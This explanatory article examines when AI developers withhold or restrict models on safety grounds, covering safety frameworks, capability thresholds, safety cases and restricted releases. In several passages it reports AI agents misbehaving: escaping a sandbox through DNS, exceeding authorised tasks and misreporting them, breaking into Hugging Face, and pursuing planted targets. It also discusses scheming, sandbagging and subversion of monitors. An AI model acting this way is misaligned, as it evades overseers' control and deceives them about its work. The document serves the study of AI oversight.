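# When an AI developer should refuse a deployment or licensing deal on safety grounds

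## What counts as refusing a deployment or a licensing deal?

AI developers sometimes decline to release a model, or to sell it on the terms a customer wants, because they judge that doing so would be unsafe. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after tests. According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), the model exceeded its authorised tasks in those tests and misreported what it had done. In February 2026, Anthropic rejected contract terms that would have let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for any lawful purpose.

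OpenAI withheld a model from everyone outside the company. Anthropic kept selling Claude and offered to keep selling it to the Pentagon, but declined the Pentagon's terms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explains that the company objected to two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An "any lawful use" clause would have allowed both wherever they were legal.

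A government can also refuse a deployment, by withholding permission before a release or withdrawing it afterwards. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain permission before any foreign national could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the grounds but switched both models off for all customers to comply. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. They also describe a case between a company's refusal and a government's. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June only as a preview for partners the administration had approved, at the government's request.

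A chatbot declining to answer a question does not count as refusing a deployment, although AI researchers call that a refusal too. The chatbot is turning down a single request after its developer has already decided to deploy it.

### What the developer is deciding about

Deployment means making a model available for use within the company, by selected customers or by the public. General release is deployment to anyone who accepts the standard terms. A licensing deal is a contract that lets a customer use a model or hold a copy of it.

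Internal use belongs on the list because a model can cause trouble before any customer uses it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) was in training and was supposed to have no internet connection. It exploited a weakness in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and it stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but the incident shows why deciding against release does not eliminate the risk. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that development inside the company has to be safe too, but that the bar is "extremely high" for what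 it ships to users.

Whether a developer can take a deployment back depends mostly on where the model runs. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer. Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer can monitor and switch off, and customers send their requests there. OpenAI gave an example in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy. It and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. If the hackers had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI.

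Publishing a model's weights is permanent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls the step irreversible, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's point that nobody can roll back all the copies. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on data they choose. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them, and that more fine-tuning can revive them. A developer that has trained a model to hide a dangerous skill therefore cannot count on the skill staying hidden.

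| Form of deployment | Who decides | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer alone | Yes, by stopping the model, though not the effects of what it has already done |
| Limited access, hosted | The developer, sometimes with a government approving the list of customers | Yes, by closing the accounts |
| General release, hosted | The developer, unless a government intervenes | Yes, at the price of cutting off every user |
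| Customer contract | Developer and customer together | In part: notice periods and the customer's reliance on the model slow it down |
| Transfer of weights | The developer, once; afterwards whoever holds a copy | No |

The last two rows can overlap, since a developer may agree by contract to give the weights to a single customer. This is less drastic than publishing them because the developer knows whom to sue if the customer breaks the terms, but the developer still loses the ability to shut the model off.

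### Safeguards and the risk that remains

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as a misuse filter, monitoring or restricted access. One of Fable 5's safeguards passed requests about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than five per cent of sessions, according to an Anthropic figure reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026). Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards.

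Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The decision to deploy depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk.

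That document is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which protections before training or deployment continues. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which these rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. To judge whether the protections are good enough, a group of senior OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company's leadership accept or reject that recommendation, with oversight from a board committee, so the people who decide on a refusal are usually those who run the business.

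A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI promises a similar document, which justifies accepting the risk and names foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Developers often argue from marginal risk, the risk a deployment adds to what other available systems already make possible. OpenAI did so before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its staff fine-tuned the model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and that it still stayed below the company's "High" threshold. They then compared it with other models whose weights were already public and found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one scored at or near the same level. Anthropic used the same reasoning against the government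 in June 2026, when it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the software flaws at issue. The argument is fair as long as the systems already available are harmless, but if they are dangerous, each developer can excuse its own release by pointing to the others.

### Four possible answers

A developer considering a release or a contract can accept, accept with conditions, delay or refuse. These choices differ in who benefits and, more importantly, in who bears the risk.

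If the developer accepts a deal, it earns revenue and the customer gets the model. Much of the risk falls on people outside the deal, such as patients at a hospital whose computers an attacker uses the model to disable. Economists call this kind of harm to third parties a negative externality. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and almost none of those victims would be parties to the deal. Outsiders can also benefit, for instance when a company uses the model to find and fix flaws in software they rely on.

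Conditions move part of the burden back to the two parties, leaving outsiders with only the remaining risk. Anthropic admits that many users found Fable 5's filters too broad, and that keeping customer data for 30 days hurt it with customers. A developer can also restrict who may use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a select group of companies under the name Project Glasswing to give them time to strengthen their defences, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

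A delay gives everyone more time, which helps only if somebody uses it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI released the model the following month and later shelved its successor. During a delay, customers wait, the developer loses sales, and its rivals catch up. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that critics of the Fable 5 shutdown thought it gave Chinese developers weeks to catch up.

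A developer that refuses outright gives up everything it would have gained from the deal. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The customer then either goes without the model or buys another. Refusal protects outsiders only to the extent that the customer finds no replacement or finds a less dangerous one.

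In practice, a delay can be hard to tell from a refusal. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describe the same announcement, one as a delay and the other as a cancellation. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests that a later version could. The clearest test is whether the developer has named a date or a condition for going ahead, and as of 29 September 2026 OpenAI had given no new date. Most of the industry's caution has stopped short of refusal. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists early access for selected partners, slower releases and a partial pause in work at OpenAI, but reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

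### What each side gets without a deal

How hard it is for a party to refuse a deal depends on its outside option, which is what it gets without a deal. Its walk-away point is the terms at which it is as well off refusing as accepting.

Suppose serving a customer would cost a developer $30 million, and the same computers would otherwise earn it a profit of $20 million. The developer's walk-away price, the lowest it would accept, is then $50 million. Suppose also that the model is worth $130 million to the customer, and that a rival's product would leave the customer $40 million better off after paying for it. The customer will then pay up to $90 million. Any price between $50 million and $90 million suits both, but neither limit includes harm to outsiders unless someone adds it.

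Terms other than price work the same way. Anthropic would walk away from a Pentagon deal rather than drop its two excluded uses. The Pentagon could turn to another supplier, and Amodei promised to help it switch smoothly if it did. By his account, officials also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry. Threats like these worsen the developer's outside option because without a deal it stands to lose more than that one customer.

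### Why outsiders often cannot tell the reason

A refusal is on safety grounds when the developer's reason is the harm the deployment might do. Developers also turn deals down because the price is too low, because a law or an earlier contract prevents them, or because the association would embarrass them. One way to tell these refusals apart is to ask what would change the developer's answer. More money would reverse a commercial refusal, a change in the law would reverse a legal one, and a shift in public opinion could reverse one made to avoid embarrassment. Only better safeguards or new evidence about the risk should reverse a safety refusal.

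Amodei's two objections give different results on this test. He calls today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, so better technology and proper oversight could in principle change his mind. No improvement in the model would remove his objection to mass surveillance, because he worries about a model that does the job well. That objection is a judgement about liberty, though the harm he has in mind would still fall on outsiders. A stricter law would have removed the dispute, because "any lawful use" would then have excluded the surveillance.

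The public can seldom apply the test, because the developer holds the evidence. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the Free Press Journal points out that the newspaper's report did not identify them. Customers who are denied a model also cannot tell from the restriction alone why the developer imposed it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement, whereas OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, and warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

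A company can also have mixed motives for holding back a model. The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The announcement also came on the eve of its own developer conference and after a summer of security incidents. OpenAI may well have wanted to look careful that week and also had a deceptive model that it had good reason to hold back. Anthropic, which filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, has a reputation to protect as well.

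Some observers look at what a company gives up when it makes a safety claim. The blog post *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026) compares many past warnings from AI companies to showing off at a product launch, but gives more weight to OpenAI's actions in August 2026, when the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on a model it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Few companies halt expensive work for show, so the pause is evidence that OpenAI had a serious reason, but that reason could have been fear of a regulator or a lawsuit. An independent reviewer with access to the tests could help determine the reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said at the time of the GPT-6 Astra slowdown that no such reviewer was in place, and that the Trump administration was still working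 out its rules for reviewing models before release.

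## What thresholds do developers set for holding a model back?

The idea behind today's thresholds dates from 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023) proposed that developers assess a model's dangers before release, use the results to decide how widely to deploy it, and not deploy it at all if it carries severe risks that no precaution could mitigate. Anthropic adopted a policy along these lines, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

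Under all three, the developer identifies a way severe harm could occur and decides how capable a model would have to be to make it possible. It then tests the model, judges the safeguards, and releases, restricts or withholds the model. OpenAI followed these steps with GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. Astra was the first model the company placed in its highest danger category.

### How OpenAI reached a decision on Astra

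Before it has a model to test, OpenAI decides which dangers to track closely. A danger must meet all five of its criteria. There must be a plausible route from AI to the harm, and staff must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe. It must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. And it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. Three fields currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. It now deals with political manipulation through its usage rules, so a model could become extremely good at manipulating voters without reaching a threshold.

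OpenAI defines dangerous levels of ability for each field. A model is High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented one. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert create a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

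In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can, with no human involved, produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-protected, real-world critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A model also qualifies if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. OpenAI is then to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

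To see how dangerous a model could be, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available, because an attacker would try to do the same. It treats the result as a minimum, since better tools may later draw out more ability. It runs automated tests first, with scores set in advance that indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. Experts then investigate if the results leave doubt.

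In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, gives further evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but that benchmark starts from known flaws, and some of the answers might have been in the training data. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while doing so. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

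This is strong evidence, though it does not exactly match the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI described detailed results for only a few. The company used its judgement and, in this case, decided against its own commercial interest. Because "many" is vague, a developer that wanted to avoid the label could argue that its model had not yet broken into enough systems.

OpenAI had to guard against both misuse of Astra by people and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent, but if they were, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals within eight tries. OpenAI also runs classifiers, automated filters that screen for abuse, and looks for harmful accounts afterwards.

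To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI drew on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra did so in none. A result of zero is more reassuring the more tests were run. After 300 tests without a failure, for instance, one could be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

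The Safety Advisory Group receives the findings in two reports, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and chose a restricted release that limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

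Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The company did not halt all work on Astra. After the two-week pause in some of its training, it continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls, and it restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared the model Critical. But the rule demands a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable protections. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described several by 18 August, including stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools.

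When OpenAI wrote the framework, it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical, but it did not publish an update first. It published an account of the measures it had taken, but no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check whether those measures were enough.

### Has OpenAI rewritten its framework?

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from December 2023. No new version seems to have come out by early December 2026, so the text of 15 April 2025 apparently remains in force. OpenAI still uses the framework's labels. On 5 November it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, as Critical and released it to a small group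 of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A Critical rating has twice led to a restricted release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a broader description of the company's practice. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group can examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee supervises them. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm. It does not yet trust alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, to do this.

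The new stages address a gap. The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a check just before release would never have caught it. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry agree on capability thresholds. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. A single score would leave less room for interpretation than the Critical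 definition does, but perplexity measures general ability, so it could miss a middling model with one dangerous skill.

Pachocki himself accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

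### How the three companies' rules differ

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Frontier Safety Framework (2025) |
| Thresholds | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and self-improvement | Include automated AI research and novel biological or chemical weapons | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
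| What the company must show | That safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | A Risk Report that argues, claim by claim, how large the remaining risk is | A safety case when a model reaches a critical level |
| Who decides | The chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 rules | Internal councils, under the rules of February 2025 |

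Anthropic's 2024 rules also required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes later changes to how the company governs and reviews its risk reports. Google DeepMind's February 2025 rules named its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that could approve a response. All of these bodies are internal to the two companies. Anthropic's trust is probably the most independent of them, but the 2024 rules only entitled it to information about a deployment and did not let it veto one.

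The companies also differ in what happens when they cannot show that a model is safe. OpenAI's text still includes the word "halt". According to Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, version 3 of Anthropic's policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally in that situation. Anthropic instead relies more on publishing its reasoning and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates.

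One of those goals was to develop an internal jailbreak-finding method that would match the combined efforts of hundreds of outside testers. Anthropic reached it in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic had set the goal with only "moderate confidence" of success, and missing it would not by itself have stopped a release, though a goal like this probably makes models safer.

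The August 2026 Risk Report covers several models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one. It sets out eight numbered claims in its argument on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than staff believe, which would make good results less reliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

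Anthropic's thresholds may already have had an effect. In November 2026 the company announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This is weak evidence, because the Swedish site based its item on the headline and opening lines of a *Financial Times* article. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate framework for their legal duties. OpenAI's covers loss of control, including conduct by a model that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

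### Capability, expected harm or a safety case

A developer can decide whether to hold a model back based on what the model can do, how much harm the developer expects it to cause, or whether the developer can argue convincingly that the model is safe. The frameworks mix these approaches, but they can lead to different decisions about the same model.

| Kind of threshold | Question for the developer | When it holds the model back |
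|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Can the model do this dangerous thing? | It can, and the required safeguards are missing |
| Numerical risk limit | How likely is harm, and how large? | The estimate exceeds the limit |
| Safety case | Does the evidence support a claim of safety for this use? | The argument has a hole that nobody can close |

Capability thresholds are the most practical of these because a developer can test for an ability before anyone is harmed. They also give developers advance warning. For example, OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about seven months before it rated Astra Critical, and strengthened its protections with each launch in between. Capability thresholds also save money, because expensive safeguards are required only when a model is capable enough to need them.

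Capability is only one part of risk. Astra is much less dangerous when only a few vetted testers can use it than when its weights are public, but its capability rating would be the same in both cases. Tests can also understate capability. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use, as a problem that needs more research.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. A company might revise a threshold because it has learned more about the danger or because a model is about to cross it. Outsiders can tell which only if they see the old wording, the new wording and the reasons for the change.

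#### What nuclear power and aviation do

Some industries set numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks are no more than one accident that damages the reactor core per 10,000 years of operating a reactor, and no more than one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 years. A fleet of 100 reactors that barely met both would average one damaged core a century and one large early release every thousand years.

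The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft calls for any single catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The agency based this limit on past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which gives one in ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

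Under a limit on expected harm from AI, a developer would multiply the probability of each disaster by its size and add up the results. Suppose society accepted one expected death a year from a model. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an attack that killed 1,000 people would reach that limit. If the attack killed a million, the annual chance could be no higher than one in a million.

A numerical limit on the probability of severe harm would be useful mainly because developers would have to say how much risk they are accepting. OpenAI gives figures for the size of a severe harm but none for its probability. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a reader cannot tell whether that means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic's "very unlikely" is just as unclear. With numbers, people could compare companies, add up the risk from several models, and argue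 about whether the total was acceptable.

The argument against numerical risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well. Developers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials. Nuclear engineers avoid much of this testing by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which they know from decades of operation. AI developers have no comparable record. Their systems also face attackers who change tactics when an attack fails, so a failure rate measured one month may not hold the next.

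A developer under commercial pressure could reach whatever risk estimate it needed by choosing optimistic assumptions. For now, a numerical limit on risk would be more useful for deciding how strict a capability threshold should be than as a pass-or-fail test for models. It would still expose disagreements that phrases like "very unlikely" hide.

#### What reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

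A safety case can cover both a model's abilities and its safeguards, and it must apply to a particular use. OpenAI now uses safety cases too. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese outlet IT之家, the company asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepts that this slows releases. Because a safety case sets out the steps of its argument, critics can challenge each one. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind opened their reasoning to such criticism in 2025 by publishing a safety case about scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals that its developers do not want.

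DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company. To do so, a model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these abilities. The argument therefore depends on whether both are necessary and whether the tests can show that one is missing.

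*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six reviewers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the safety organisation SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each reviewer spent about a day a week examining the case over three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests, but they found serious problems with the argument's scope and main premise.

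DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that the definition was "the purview of society". That is a fair point about who should have the final say, but it gives a reviewer nothing to check. The reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome. An error in one of those products could reach far more people than an error in a research experiment. It was also unclear whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5.

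DeepMind based the premise about stealth on a comparison with people. It reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, so a model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled. The reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy with little evidence, and offered two counter-examples in which nobody had to hide anything to cause severe damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

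The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. A defender of DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, whereas the safety case is about deliberate sabotage, which supervisors might notice more easily. But a saboteur would only need to make one harmful change look like an honest mistake. That takes some skill at deception, but perhaps not as much as the best human deceivers have, and the safety case holds only if sabotage requires that much.

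The reviewers also pointed out that the safety case has no expiry date. It relies on the model lacking situational awareness and the skills needed for stealth, but situational awareness and some of those skills are useful in a commercial product, so DeepMind will be working to improve them. The reviewers recommended that a case like this state what new behaviour would invalidate it.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, and some of the documents they could not find may exist inside the company. Two of them tried to weigh the test evidence formally, which was a useful discipline but gave results they could not directly use. The review shows that DeepMind's published argument did not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, but it does not show that the model was dangerous. Six people reading part-time could find this out because DeepMind had published its argument.

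The best argument for letting outsiders in is that a developer writing its own safety case tends to look for evidence in its favour. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to check four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

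The outside assessors will publish their findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's chief executive still decides whether to release the model.

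## What happened when developers held models back?

Developers were holding models back before any of them had published a threshold. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible continuations of any text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had trained and published their own copy. OpenAI lost little by waiting because it had no product to sell, though critics accused it of seeking publicity.

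ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* recalls that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous and later unveiled ChatGPT. The warning now looks wrong about GPT-2 itself, since the full model has been public for seven years and anyone can use far better text generators for free. The general worry about machine-written spam and fakery was reasonable but early. There was also a case for releasing the small model first, because OpenAI could never take back published weights and starting small limited the damage if it had misjudged.

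In 2019 OpenAI was guessing at what people might do with its model. By 2026 developers had watched their models break into real software.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the Project Glasswing companies in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Only Anthropic knows how large that lead was or when the model was ready to sell.

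In June the company released Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as the first public model in the Mythos class. The public got the general abilities of Mythos after about four months, but with filters on cybersecurity and biology.

The temporary restriction has become a permanent division. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, both running on the same underlying model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. Fable 5.2 blocks most cybersecurity tasks and is on general sale. Mythos 5.2 has fewer restrictions and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* explains that security professionals can apply for it through a verification programme. This arrangement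 is much cheaper for Anthropic than holding the whole model back, because it can earn money from the model while keeping the most dangerous capabilities from unvetted users. It also makes the public's safety depend on the filters, because both products have the same underlying abilities.

### GPT-6 Astra

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the August slowdown of Astra might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber concerns. Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos Preview for much the same reason four months earlier, so the claim holds only if it refers to development.

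When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it reserved the most advanced hacking functions for its testers. It planned to give approved defenders access next through Daybreak Blue, the lower of two access tiers for security work. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, offers models OpenAI trained specifically for hacking tasks.

The tiers make a large difference. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports an OpenAI test from August that used requests for help with tasks such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent of the requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent with its standard safeguards and 2 per cent through Daybreak Blue. At least for this kind of work, an approved defender on Daybreak Blue got almost no more help than an ordinary customer.

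Some security researchers have complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI does not bear this downside of its caution. If an attacker breaks into someone's systems because a defender could not get the right tool, that victim is as much an outsider as someone attacked with Astra.

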